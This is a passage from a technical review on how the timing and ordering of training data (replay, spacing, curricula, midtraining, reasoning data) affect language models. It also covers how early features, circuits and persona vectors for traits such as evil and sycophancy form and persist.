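Finally, the steps between exposures only erase learning in the toy model, so the model leaves out path dependence. Path dependence is the main argument for front-loading, and the calculation can't test it.

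A real experiment shows how much these omissions can matter. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* gave 150-million-parameter models 4 million tokens of targeted text (mathematics, code or instructions) in a run of 4 billion tokens. It varied how much of the targeted text appeared in the final stage and how much general web text was mixed into that stage. For mathematics and instructions, the worst schedule tried was the one the toy model predicts to be best, with all the targeted text at the very end and no web text mixed in.

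They expressed the improvements as data efficiency, meaning how many times more targeted text the all-at-the-end schedule would need to do as well.

| Targeted text | All in the final stage, mixed with general text | Best schedule, with some allowed earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.53× | 1.53× |
| Mathematics | 1.85× | 2.49× |
| Instructions | 2.06× | 4.80× |

Saturation is a likely reason, since a model that trains repeatedly on a small block of text starts to overfit it. But the researchers measured loss on unseen text of the same kind, which tests general skill rather than memory for particular passages. The design also treats everything before the final stage as one block, so the results show a benefit from starting before that stage but can't isolate any benefit from starting in the first tenth of training.

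### How much old data prevents forgetting

Replay can mean showing the model the same passages again or showing it new samples of the same kind of text. Most studies of language models use new samples, at least in part. This kind of replay protects a skill or a style, but it can't refresh a fact that the new samples don't mention.

A fair test of replay has to count the replayed tokens toward the training total. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) does this by replacing one new token with each old one, so a 100-billion-token stage with 5 percent replay has 95 billion tokens of new text. Its 405-million-parameter models trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile and then on either a newer English collection or German text. A higher peak learning rate in the second stage made them learn the new text better but forget more of the old.

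The most systematic measurements come from Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*. They pretrained models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of text while mixing in between 0 and 5 percent pretraining data. Across 1,500 runs, this formula predicted the loss on pretraining text after fine-tuning with an average error of about half a percent:

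$$L = L_0 + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)\,N\big)^{\alpha}} + E$$

Here $L_0$ is the loss before fine-tuning, $D$ the number of different fine-tuning tokens, $N$ the number of parameters and $p$ the share of pretraining data in the mixture. The other letters are constants, which differ between kinds of text. Forgetting increases with the amount of new data and decreases with model size. Because $B$ is in the hundreds or thousands, a tiny $p$ has the same effect on forgetting as making the model several times larger. The fitted constants imply that the middle term shrinks to the following shares of its value without replay:

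| Fine-tuning text | 0.1% pretraining data | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 18% | 4% | 1% |
| GitHub code | 57% | 18% | 7% |
| Court opinions | 83% | 37% | 13% |
| Wikipedia | 87% | 49% | 24% |

Bethune and colleagues' rule of thumb is that 1 percent old data is enough. It works best on text very unlike the pretraining data, where forgetting is worst. The constant $E$ stays at about 0.05 whatever the share of old data, because fine-tuning at a constant learning rate partly undoes the benefit of the earlier learning-rate decay.

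The runs replayed very little pretraining text. In one, the model had trained on only about 600,000 replayed tokens when it performed best on the new text. When the researchers repeated a small, fixed set of pretraining tokens during longer fine-tuning, the model overfitted that set and its loss on other pretraining text rose.

The 1 percent rule can't be applied directly to what a model learns in the first tenth of pretraining. The fine-tuning lasted 12,000 steps at a thirtieth of the peak learning rate, and hundreds of thousands of steps near the peak may require more replay. Average loss can also stay low while the model forgets rare facts. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* reports that 10 percent replay preserved a substantial amount of earlier knowledge, and that at the same replay share, models forgot less when the replayed data covered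 a wider range of facts.

Replay can use examples the model generates itself instead of the original data. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), a model with 2 million parameters learned addition, digit reversal, sorting and modular addition in turn. It forgot none of the earlier tasks when it also trained on its own examples of them. These tasks are simple enough for the model to generate near-perfect examples, but doing the same for a broad body of knowledge would be much harder.

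A developer can also replay old data only when the model shows signs of forgetting it. *Replay on Demand* (2026) adds replay when loss on a sample of old text rises above its level before the new training began. This reduced forgetting on test tasks compared with no replay, but the method can only detect forgetting that raises loss on this sample.

### Spacing and recency

People remember material better when they spread their study sessions out. Part of this advantage may be recency, since the last of several spaced sessions is closer to the test. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) demonstrates this in a simulated memory store, which is not a language model. Each of 100 facts appeared three times, and each copy grew noisier with age. After 30 simulated days, retention was 99 percent with long gaps between repetitions and 23 percent with no gaps. Long gaps helped because one copy of each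 fact was always fairly fresh, not because spacing made the stored facts more durable.

The same problem affects a comparison by Liao and colleagues, in which periodic replay worked better than 100 passes at once and used less compute. Under the periodic schedule, the model had been trained on the text more recently. To isolate the effect of spacing, an experiment has to hold the time since the last exposure fixed. Tirumala and colleagues found that spacing had only a very small effect on how much their models eventually retained.

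Spacing has a clearer role in preventing overfitting. In *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) first measured how long a 100-million-parameter model retains ordinary web text. The model's advantage on text it had seen over unseen text mostly disappeared within 1 to 5 billion tokens. The forgetting curves were the same for checkpoints from 20 billion to 500 billion tokens into the run. Because the learning rate was constant, this is good evidence that further training alone doesn't slow forgetting, at least in a small model.

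They then trained models repeatedly on the same 0.8 billion tokens of mathematics, with different amounts of web text added to each pass. Accuracy on a mathematics test rose, then fell as the models overfitted.

| Tokens in each pass | Passes before accuracy peaked |
|---|---|
| 0.85B | about 30 |
| 0.95B | about 125 |
| 1.6B | about 175 |

Doubling the pass again to 3.2 billion tokens brought no further improvement. Zuo and colleagues take this as support for waiting until the model has begun to forget before repeating the data. But lengthening the pass from 0.85 to 0.95 billion tokens widens the gap between repeats by only 12 percent, which hardly seems enough to allow four times as many passes. It also triples the amount of web text in each pass, so variety may matter more than spacing. Consistent with this, they found that adding just 0.05 billion tokens of web text to pure mathematics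 greatly improved accuracy.

The strongest claims for scheduling individual examples come from Atreya, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *When to Review*. They adapted SuperMemo-2, a flashcard algorithm, to the continued pretraining of two small chat models. A typical example that the model predicts well returns at intervals of 1, 6, 15, 38 and 95 steps. One that it predicts badly restarts the schedule. Old examples took up a nominal 20 percent of each batch, whether the researchers scheduled them or drew them at random.

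Before the new training, the 3-billion-parameter model correctly answered 50.2 percent of questions about older Wikipedia text. Afterwards it scored 43.0 percent with no replay, 46.2 percent with random replay and 51.6 percent with scheduled replay. The gap between random and scheduled replay is modest for a test of 500 questions, where each score has a sampling error of about 2 points.

The 1.1-billion-parameter model shows a much larger gap, 25.2 against 49.0 percent, but those results are hard to trust. Without replay it scored 11.7 percent on multiple-choice questions. If these had four options, as in the benchmark they imitate, guessing would have scored 25 percent, so the model may have lost the ability to answer in the right format rather than the facts. Another reason for doubt is that scheduled replay worked only at a share of 20 percent. At 5 and 35 percent the model scored about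 23 percent, although at 35 percent it could review more old text.

Random replay also reduced the larger model's score on school mathematics from 77.6 to 6.8 percent, below the 38.8 percent it scored without replay. Atreya and colleagues suggest that replay may interfere with reasoning, but they trained only one model per condition, so a failed training run could also explain the low score. Their scheduler can also fill unused places in a batch with the other kind of data, so the actual share of old text may have differed between the methods.

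### Anticipatory recovery

All these schedules are based on the assumption that a model keeps forgetting material until it sees it again. In *Reawakening knowledge*, Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) found an exception. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on 100 news articles, taking ten steps on each before moving to the next, and went through the articles five times in the same order.

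During the second pass, loss on the first article rose as expected until about the sixtieth article, then began to fall. The model recovered more than half of what it had forgotten about the first article before seeing it again. The same happened for the other articles. When the researchers shuffled the order on every pass, loss on each article kept rising until it came back.

Larger models recovered more, with a sharp increase between 160 million and 410 million parameters. Networks starting from random weights also showed the effect, though more weakly. The effect persisted when the text changed slightly on each pass and when cycles contained up to 200 articles. It was stronger with Adam, a close relative of AdamW, than with plain gradient descent.

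This seems to happen because the model comes to treat neighboring articles as similar, even though their subjects are unrelated. After several passes, training on one article lowers the loss on those just before and just after it. Yang and colleagues reproduced this in a small simulation with some weights that adapt quickly to the current item and others that change slowly. At each step, the slow weights move the current item's solution closer to the previous item's, until the solutions form a circle in the order of training. As training moves around the circle, the fast weights approach each item's solution before the item returns. The real model's weights traced a similar path, making one turn per pass.

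In the toy model, retention depends only on the number of steps since an exposure, but here it also depends on what the model trained on during those steps, and it can rise without new exposure. The model here forgot less with each pass, as Cao and colleagues' pretrained networks did.

Yang and colleagues did not test anticipatory recovery at pretraining scale. Their largest model had 2.8 billion parameters, and even a cycle of 200 articles covers only about half a million training tokens, assuming 256 tokens per article and ten steps on each. Ordinary pretraining also shuffles its data and shows most documents only once or a few times, and shuffling removed the effect even in the small experiment. A lesson that appears only in the first tenth of a run does not return later, so the model has no repeat to anticipate.

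## Curriculum learning and the timing of capability data

A curriculum determines the order of the whole dataset, usually from easy to hard or from low to high quality, whereas a replay schedule determines when a model sees the same material again. Researchers mostly sort data to make training more efficient, but sorting is also relevant to persistence, because an easy-to-hard order puts the easiest text only at the beginning of the run.

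### Easy text first

Entrants in the BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, train models on fewer than 10 million or 100 million words to match the amount of language a child might encounter, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). *CLIMB* (2023), an entry in the 10-million-word track, tested curricula that restricted the vocabulary early in training, reordered the examples and varied the training task. None consistently beat the team's own model trained without a curriculum. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the most consistent gains in the first competition came from architecture, training objectives, preprocessing and hyperparameter searches. It also reports one case in which a curriculum significantly improved results. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) found that scores in the next competition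 correlated strongly with training compute, so an unusual method can look good because its developers trained for longer.

Early results on larger datasets were also weak. *QuRating* (2024) sorted 30 billion tokens by how much expertise the text requires. Average benchmark performance rose by 0.6 percent when expertise increased during training and by 0.5 percent when it decreased. Because these gains were nearly equal, difficulty probably did not cause them. However, only the increasing order improved perplexity on unseen text.

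In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 models, most with 500 million parameters and trained on 10 billion tokens. They sorted text by six measures of difficulty, including readability and vocabulary diversity, and measured performance by the average score on eight benchmarks. With strict sorting, most curricula beat shuffled data for about the first 4 billion tokens, but their lead then narrowed or disappeared. The main result, that curricula reach baseline performance in 18 to 45 percent fewer steps, therefore mostly reflects faster early learning.

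Their most relevant experiment used a curriculum only as a warm-up. One model trained first on 10 billion tokens sorted by vocabulary diversity, then on another 10 billion in random order. The comparison model trained on the same 20 billion tokens with both halves shuffled. The first model finished 2.6 percent ahead. Because the two models differed only in the order of the first half, this is fairly direct evidence of path dependence. Another version switched from sorted to random data at the best checkpoint of the sorted phase, skipping the most difficult text, and finished 3.5 percent ahead.

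In a longer run of 100 billion tokens, the warm-up still gave an advantage of about 3.1 percent. However, Zhang and colleagues held the learning rate constant, whereas most developers lower it at the end of training. The advantage might shrink during that final decay.

In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained models of 14 million to 1 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, using three linguistic curricula or random order. All the models went through the same sequence of phases, and the curricula mainly changed how long each phase lasted. Reversing one curriculum removed much of its accuracy advantage. The curricula also made training more stable, but less so in the larger models.

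### Good data last

Midtraining is a simple curriculum, and OLMo 2, Phi-4 and LongCat-Flash were all trained with it. Sorting individual documents by quality takes this idea further, but it produced little benefit in earlier studies.

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, argue that when a curriculum puts the best documents last, lowering the learning rate at the end of training shrinks the updates from those documents. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens, either shuffled or sorted by a quality score. For some models, they replaced learning-rate decay with a weighted average of the last six checkpoints, which also reduces noise but leaves the updates at full size.

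| Order of documents | End of training | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | Learning rate decays | 50.56 |
| Worst to best | Learning rate decays | 50.34 |
| Shuffled | Constant rate, checkpoints averaged | 49.94 |
| Worst to best | Constant rate, checkpoints averaged | 50.95 |

Sorting helped only when the learning rate stayed high. The advantage over the best shuffled model was 0.39 points, which could be chance, but combining averaging with a mild decay, to about a third of the peak learning rate, increased it to 1.64 points. The differences in validation loss are larger but less convincing, because the validation text was also high-quality and so resembled the text the sorted models saw last.

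Luo and colleagues also tried the reverse order, with the best documents only at the start. At a constant learning rate, loss on high-quality text rose gradually as training moved on to worse documents. This agrees with the evidence that models lose what they learned from early data once similar data stops appearing.

In a version with separate pretraining and midtraining phases, sorting the data in both phases raised the average by 1.20 points over shuffled data with decay. Sorting only the midtraining data brought no gain. The order of the pretraining data therefore seems to matter. The researchers suggest this may be because the model has more time to forget the worst documents.

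Some developers have adopted this approach. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a low-budget model trained on documents in ascending order of quality, with a constant learning rate at the end and six checkpoints averaged together. Others keep the decay but change its shape. In the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), adding more curated data in the last 10 percent of training helped when the learning rate had stayed constant until then, but slightly hurt when the rate had been falling along a cosine curve. The developers suspect that the model needs time to adapt to the new mixture, and that the cosine schedule leaves the learning rate too low for this.

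### A theory of late placement

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, derived when late placement should work. They studied a simple regression problem in which good data has less noise than bad data but teaches the same thing. After training for time $T$ at a constant learning rate $\eta$, the remaining error is roughly

$$E(T) \approx T^{-s} + \eta\int_0^T K(T-t)\,\frac{\sigma^2(t)}{b(t)}\,dt, \qquad K(u) = (u+1)^{-(2-1/\beta)}$$

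The first term is what the model has yet to learn, which shrinks with training. The second is noise from the data, where $\sigma^2(t)$ is the noise level at time $t$ and $b(t)$ is the batch size. The constants $s$ and $\beta$ describe the problem. Noise from time $t$ fades according to $K$, so noisy data does the least damage at the beginning, and with a constant batch size the clean data should come at the end. But if noise is the main obstacle and the batch size grows at the best rate, the timing of the clean data makes no difference.

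In this theory, early data can leave only noise that fades. The main argument for placing data early is that later data can build on it, and the theory rules this out by assumption.

It did lead to a useful midtraining recipe of reducing the batch size when the good data arrives and increasing it again near the end. Smaller batches allow more updates from the same text. On a 15-billion-parameter model with 108 billion tokens of midtraining, the recipe raised average accuracy by 1.70 points over a schedule with a constant learning rate and late decay, and by 2.98 points over cosine decay.

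### How late is best

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* tested placement with a fixed amount of good data. Its main model had 630 million parameters and trained on 200 billion tokens of web text, then on 21 billion more, of which 2.1, 5.2 or 10 billion were mathematics. If mathematics makes up a share $\alpha$ of this last stage and a share $\gamma$ of each batch once it appears, it has to start at

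$$\tau = T\left(1 - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\right)$$

where $T$ is now the length of the stage. With $\alpha$ at 10 percent, pure mathematics fills the last tenth of the stage, while a half-and-half mixture fills the last fifth.

The best time to introduce the mathematics depended on the learning rate. Starting it earlier and mixing it with web text gave a lower loss on mathematics when the rate fell throughout the stage, but saving it all for the end was best when the rate stayed constant. The same reversal occurred in a 3-billion-parameter model. In all 19 sets of runs that varied the start of the decay, the best schedule kept the learning rate high after the mathematics arrived and lowered it only in the last 10 to 40 percent of the remaining steps.

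"Earlier" here still means late in the run, because the entire stage is the last 9.5 percent of it. The experiment shows that developers can hold data back too long, but it gives no reason to move the data to the beginning.

Most of these comparisons also end before post-training. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, models with 1 and 8 billion parameters did better after fine-tuning when their learning rate had never decayed. A schedule that looks best at the end of pretraining may therefore not produce the best assistant.

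### Reasoning data in pretraining

Developers usually teach step-by-step reasoning late, in midtraining or post-training. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, a study from NVIDIA, instead added it to pretraining. They trained four 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. One saw only general text, and in the other three, reasoning data made up 20 percent of the mixture:

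- a large, diverse set of 336 billion tokens, with short answers of uneven quality
- a small, high-quality set of 1.2 million examples, with answers averaging over 10,000 tokens
- both sets combined.

All four models then went through supervised fine-tuning on 4.8 million reasoning samples, and the two most different ones also went through reinforcement learning. The table shows results for fine-tuning on the small, high-quality set. The tests changed between stages, so scores are comparable only within a column.

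| Reasoning data in pretraining | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 | 37.9 |
| None, with doubled fine-tuning data | 52.7 | 34.0 | – |
| Small, high-quality set | 55.0 | 37.3 | – |
| Large, diverse set | 64.1 | 46.7 | – |
| Both sets | 64.1 | 51.0 | 56.7 |

The reported average gain of 19 percent is the difference of about 19 percentage points in the last column. It compares the best pretraining recipe with none. The reported 39.3 percent gain on the AIME mathematics competitions doesn't match the paper's own scores, which differ by 25 points.

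The reasoning data was part of the mixture for the whole pretraining run, so despite its title, the study doesn't test the effect of placing that data at the start. No model received the data only in the first part of pretraining or only in midtraining. The late alternative was fine-tuning at a peak learning rate of 0.000005, one sixtieth of the peak in pretraining.

Even with twice the fine-tuning data, the model without reasoning data still scored 3.3 points below the weakest of the other three. The paper reports a gain of 7.39 points from the doubling, but this uses a baseline that seems to average over several fine-tuning datasets. In their online summary, Akter and colleagues give 4.09 points, which matches the table above. Another doubling with the same 4.09-point gain would have closed the gap to the weakest model, but not the 17-point gap to the strongest.

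The amounts of data were also unequal. Pretraining included about 200 billion tokens of reasoning data. If the fine-tuning samples averaged 10,000 tokens, one round of fine-tuning used about 48 billion tokens and the doubled version 96 billion. The paper's question is whether earlier is better at equal token counts, but none of its comparisons equalizes them.

Some of the gap may come from damage during post-training. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the model without reasoning data fell from 61.7 percent after pretraining to 41.1 percent after reinforcement learning, while the model with both sets rose from 65.4 to 72.9 percent. This accounts for about 4 of the 19 points. After fine-tuning, two of the models also scored well below the 25 percent expected from guessing on GPQA, a science test with four answer choices per question, probably because they often failed to give a usable answer.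 Pretraining on questions and answers may therefore have made the models more robust to fine-tuning as well as better at reasoning.

### A benefit that appears only after fine-tuning

Adding the small, high-quality set to the large one did not change the average score after pretraining, but raised it by 4.25 points after fine-tuning. Akter and colleagues call this a latent effect. They used different tests at the two stages, but that can't fully explain the effect, because it also appears on MATH-500, a mathematics test they used at both. On MATH-500, the model trained on both sets scored lower than the model trained on the large set alone after pretraining (59.6 against 68.4 percent) but higher after fine-tuning (90.9 against 87.5 percent).

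This looks much like savings. However, this model had already seen the small fine-tuning set in pretraining and the other model had not, so the effect may be specific to repeated data. The evidence is also a single comparison between two models.

Later training could cancel the advantage. The models pretrained with reasoning data and fine-tuned on the large, uneven set did worse in mathematics and science than the model pretrained without reasoning data and fine-tuned on the small, high-quality set. Doubling the large fine-tuning set left the average score unchanged and lowered mathematics scores by 4.9 points.

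### Small specialized datasets

Developers often have a small dataset, such as legal filings or clinical notes, that they use only for fine-tuning. In specialized pretraining, they also mix it into the pretraining data and repeat it many times. Researchers tested this on 1-billion-parameter OLMo models with 200 billion tokens of pretraining, using three datasets of about 300 million tokens each. The specialized data made up between 0.1 and 5 percent of the pretraining text. They then fine-tuned every model on the same dataset until the model's loss on unseen text of that kind stopped improving.

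| Dataset | Reduction in final loss | Saving in pretraining tokens for equal loss | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic music | 2.0% | 1.75× | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 1.56× | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40× | 23% |

The models that had seen the dataset in pretraining also lost less general ability during fine-tuning, because they had less left to learn. Replaying general text during fine-tuning helped the other models but didn't close the gap.

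Repetition eventually causes overfitting, in which loss on the repeated text keeps falling while loss on unseen text of the same kind rises. The researchers modeled the two parts separately:

$$L_{\text{unseen}}(T,\delta) = \underbrace{A\,T^{-a(\delta)} + C(\delta)}_{\text{loss on the repeated text}} + \underbrace{G(\delta)\,T^{\,g(\delta)}}_{\text{overfitting}}$$

Here $T$ is the number of pretraining tokens and $\delta$ is the share of specialized data. The first part falls more and more slowly, while the overfitting grows with every repetition. Setting the derivative to zero gives the point where further mixing begins to hurt:

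$$T^* = \left(\frac{A\,a}{G\,g}\right)^{1/(a+g)}$$

A larger share makes overfitting grow faster, so this point comes sooner. With 10 percent music, loss on unseen music began to rise after roughly 50 to 70 billion tokens, or about 20 passes through the dataset. The researchers predicted this curve from runs with 5 percent or less. They also correctly predicted that the 2 percent model would overtake the 5 percent model after about 280 billion tokens, when the 5 percent model had gone through the dataset 47 times.

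Mixing in smaller datasets throughout pretraining could do harm. For 30 million tokens of music, adding the data only in the last 20 billion tokens of training, at 1 percent, worked better than the alternatives, which included a 0.1 percent share throughout the run. Both of these schedules supply 200 million tokens of music, so the amount of repetition was equal and recency probably explains the advantage. The result contradicts the general advice to introduce specialized data as early as possible.

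### Whether the two practices conflict

The recommendations to save the best data for midtraining and to add it throughout pretraining may not conflict, because the evidence for them comes from different comparisons. The studies that favor pretraining mostly compare it with adding the data only in fine-tuning. Midtraining is closer to pretraining than to fine-tuning, since it often uses higher learning rates than fine-tuning and mixes the selected data with other text. A model that received 200 billion reasoning tokens in midtraining might have done as well as one that received them throughout pretraining.

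The practices conflict when good data is scarce and the developer can use each token only once. In that case, the evidence for placing the good data late is stronger, and it includes the placement test in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*. However, the very last steps can be too late.

Most developers can avoid the choice by repeating data. The specialized models were trained on their dataset dozens of times in pretraining and again in fine-tuning, and they did better than models that were only fine-tuned on it. Akter and colleagues likewise recommend large and diverse reasoning data in pretraining, followed by a smaller set of the best examples. Neither approach depends on the first tenth of the run. The clearest sign that the beginning itself matters is still the warm-up experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which changed the order of ordinary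 web text early in the run and involved no capability data.

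## Internal features and circuits that form early

The warm-up experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that the order of early text can change the finished model. If so, the difference must lie inside the network. Comparing the internals of successive checkpoints may reveal early learning that doesn't show in the output. It may also explain how anything learned early lasts when the optimizer heavily discounts early updates.

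### Features, probes and dictionaries

When a network processes a token, each layer produces a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called activations. Researchers treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A feature is a direction in this space that stands for something, such as a plural noun. The further the point lies in that direction, the more strongly the network represents a plural noun at that token.

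Researchers train a probe on labelled examples to look for a feature they already have in mind. If they don't want to choose features in advance, they use a sparse dictionary, which learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a list of thousands. They then read the passages that activate each direction most strongly to work out what it represents.

Dictionaries for different checkpoints list their features in different orders. *Sparse Features Through Time* successfully matched features between separate dictionaries for Pythia's 70-million-parameter model. A crosscoder avoids the matching step by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints at once:

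$$a^{\theta}(x) \approx b^{\theta} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i^{\,\theta}$$

Here $a^{\theta}(x)$ denotes the activations of checkpoint $\theta$ on token $x$, and $b^{\theta}$ is a constant. All checkpoints share $f_i(x)$, which measures how active feature $i$ is, but each checkpoint has its own direction vector $d_i^{\,\theta}$ for the feature. If the vector's length is near zero, the checkpoint lacks the feature. If its angle changes between checkpoints, the feature has rotated, meaning the network still represents the same thing but in a different direction.

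### When features appear and how long they last

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on the middle layers of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, across 32 checkpoints. Some features were already present in the random starting weights and slowly weakened during training. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens, or 0.7 percent of the run. Until then, the models had mainly learned how often single tokens and pairs of tokens occur.

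Simple features tended to come first. Features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, while features that help the model continue a repeated sequence mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. But when Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 features, the ratings correlated only weakly (0.31) with when each feature peaked. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) also reports that features for particular subjects appear at distinct points in training and at distinct model sizes.

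Most features also changed direction sharply around step 1,000, ending up nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions. They rotated slowly after that, and at the end of the run their directions were still noticeably similar to those just after the change. The first 0.7 percent of Pythia's training therefore seems a poor time to establish a lasting feature, but this is a small part of the first tenth of training.

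Ge and colleagues found that most features that formed during training were present in more than 60 percent of the checkpoints. This is stronger evidence of persistence than it sounds, because 11 of the 32 checkpoints come from before step 1,000. A feature that formed at that step could be present in at most 21 checkpoints, or 66 percent, so it had to last almost to the end of the run to exceed 60 percent. Ge and colleagues don't give the exact shares of features that lasted or vanished.

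A shared dictionary could make features look more persistent than they are. It has room for a limited number of features, so training favors those that help reconstruct many checkpoints over those that help reconstruct only a few. But the crosscoders reconstructed each checkpoint's activations about as well as dictionaries trained on that checkpoint alone, so they probably didn't miss much.

The larger problem is that the data supporting these features appears throughout training, like targeted data placed throughout a run. Nearly every batch contains plural nouns and repeated sequences, so training keeps reinforcing whatever the model uses to predict them. The persistence of these features shows that training on ordinary text preserves features that are useful for predicting ordinary text, but a feature formed by stories that appear only in the first tenth of a run might not last as long.

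### Features that remain but lose their role

Models can also stop relying on a feature for a particular task. In *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut examined how models with about 1 billion parameters match verbs to their subjects, as in "the keys are" rather than "the keys is". For each feature, they estimated how much the model's preference for the correct verb would change if the feature were switched off. They then compared the size of this effect, $E_i$, across three checkpoints:

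$$s_i^{\,c} = \frac{|E_i^{\,c}|}{\sum_{c'} |E_i^{\,c'}|}$$

A share $s_i^{\,c}$ of 100 percent means that feature $i$ affected the task only at checkpoint $c$. These are some of the features they found in Pythia:

| What the feature detects | Share at 1B tokens | 4B tokens | 286B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 53% | 33% | 15% |
| The noun "woman" | 55% | 10% | 34% |
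| Plural nouns for people | 2% | 68% | 30% |
| Prepositions | 0% | 1% | 99% |

Pythia's accuracy on these grammar tests rose above 90 percent by 4 billion tokens and then stayed about level, but the features behind it kept changing. The model came to rely less on detectors for particular words and fragments and more on detectors for whole grammatical classes. In an OLMo model, more abstract detectors continued to appear up to 3 trillion tokens. Stable behavior is therefore not evidence that a model still produces it in the same way.

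A feature can remain in the network after it stops mattering for one task, so this turnover doesn't necessarily contradict the persistence that Ge and colleagues found. The feature for "woman" even regained some of its importance after nearly losing it. Bayazit and colleagues focused on the features with the largest effects at each checkpoint, so their results don't show what share of all features persisted either.

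### Circuits that keep their method

A circuit is a small set of a model's components that together produce a particular behavior. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) looked for circuits in checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In one of its four tasks, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary".

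The researchers tested a circuit by leaving its activations unchanged and replacing those in the rest of the model with activations from an altered sentence, in which Mary gives the drink. They looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 percent of the full model's performance.

The circuit for choosing the name works in stages. Some attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, detect that one name has appeared twice. Other heads use this information to direct attention away from the repeated name. Name-mover heads then copy the remaining name, while another group lowers the probability of the repeated one.

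Individual heads gained and lost roles during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. The main head for continuing sequences, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", lost this role near the end of the run as another head took over. The model's performance on the tasks remained stable.

The method for choosing names also remained stable. Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the model's performance depended on each stage at checkpoints after the circuit had formed. The shares were generally above 50 percent, and above 70 percent for the final stage, and they did not shift dramatically when individual heads changed roles.

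The method may last only because it continues to reduce the loss, even though it resembles a foundation that later learning preserves. Models of different sizes arrived at similar methods, which suggests that the task and the data largely determined the result. But all Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order, so a shared early influence could also explain the similarity.

Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may be solvable in more ways. There may be only a few good ways to pick the right name in a sentence, but a model can have any of many different values and still predict web text well. Even among the simple tasks they studied, the circuit for choosing pronouns changed significantly late in training. Circuits were generally more stable in larger models.

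### Directions for character traits

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) comes closest to studying values. It traces four character traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor) using persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits. The study used 17 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion tokens, and 15 checkpoints of Apertus-8B, a multilingual model trained on 15 trillion tokens.

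They gave each checkpoint descriptions of a character called Alex, who was either malicious or kind, for example, and had it continue situations such as Alex finding a neighbor's wallet. Another language model scored the continuations from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. Moskvoretskii and colleagues kept those that were coherent and in character, and subtracted the average activations for one version of Alex from those for the other:

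$$v = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}, \qquad h \leftarrow h + c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The second formula describes steering, in which they added the direction to the activations $h$ while the model wrote about new situations. The typical length of the activations is $\mu$, and $c$ sets the strength of the steering. With $c = 0.5$, which they used for most traits in Olmo 3, the added vector was half as long as a typical activation.

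The first usable directions came from a checkpoint about 13 billion tokens (0.22 percent) into the run. The directions may have formed sooner, but earlier checkpoints couldn't write coherently enough in character for the method to work. By 21 billion tokens, adding the evil direction had a clear effect. When asked how Alex would deal with business competitors, the unsteered model wrote that he would make things nobody else could make, while the steered model wrote that he would kill his competitors. Random directions of the same length had almost no effect on the trait scores. Humor was much harder to steer than the other traits throughout pretraining.

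Directions from early checkpoints also worked in the finished Olmo 3 assistant, although later ones generally had a larger effect. The earliest direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the one at the end of pretraining, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Most of the direction had therefore changed, but the similarity was still far above chance, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions typically have a cosine below 0.02.

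The same trait can have several effective directions even within one checkpoint. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted the evil direction from dialogues or short stories instead of descriptions, the resulting directions had cosine similarities below 0.5 with one another, but each could make the model's writing more evil. A similarity of 0.3 between an early direction and a later one therefore doesn't mean that an unrelated representation replaced the early one. Directions at neighboring checkpoints were similar throughout the run, which suggests that the representation changed gradually rather than being lost and relearned.

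The meaning of the direction also shifted. Among the evil continuations used to calculate it, cruelty for pleasure became more common early in training, although harm as a means to an end remained the most common form. In Olmo 3 but not Apertus, the sycophantic continuations less often avoided a problem by being indirect.

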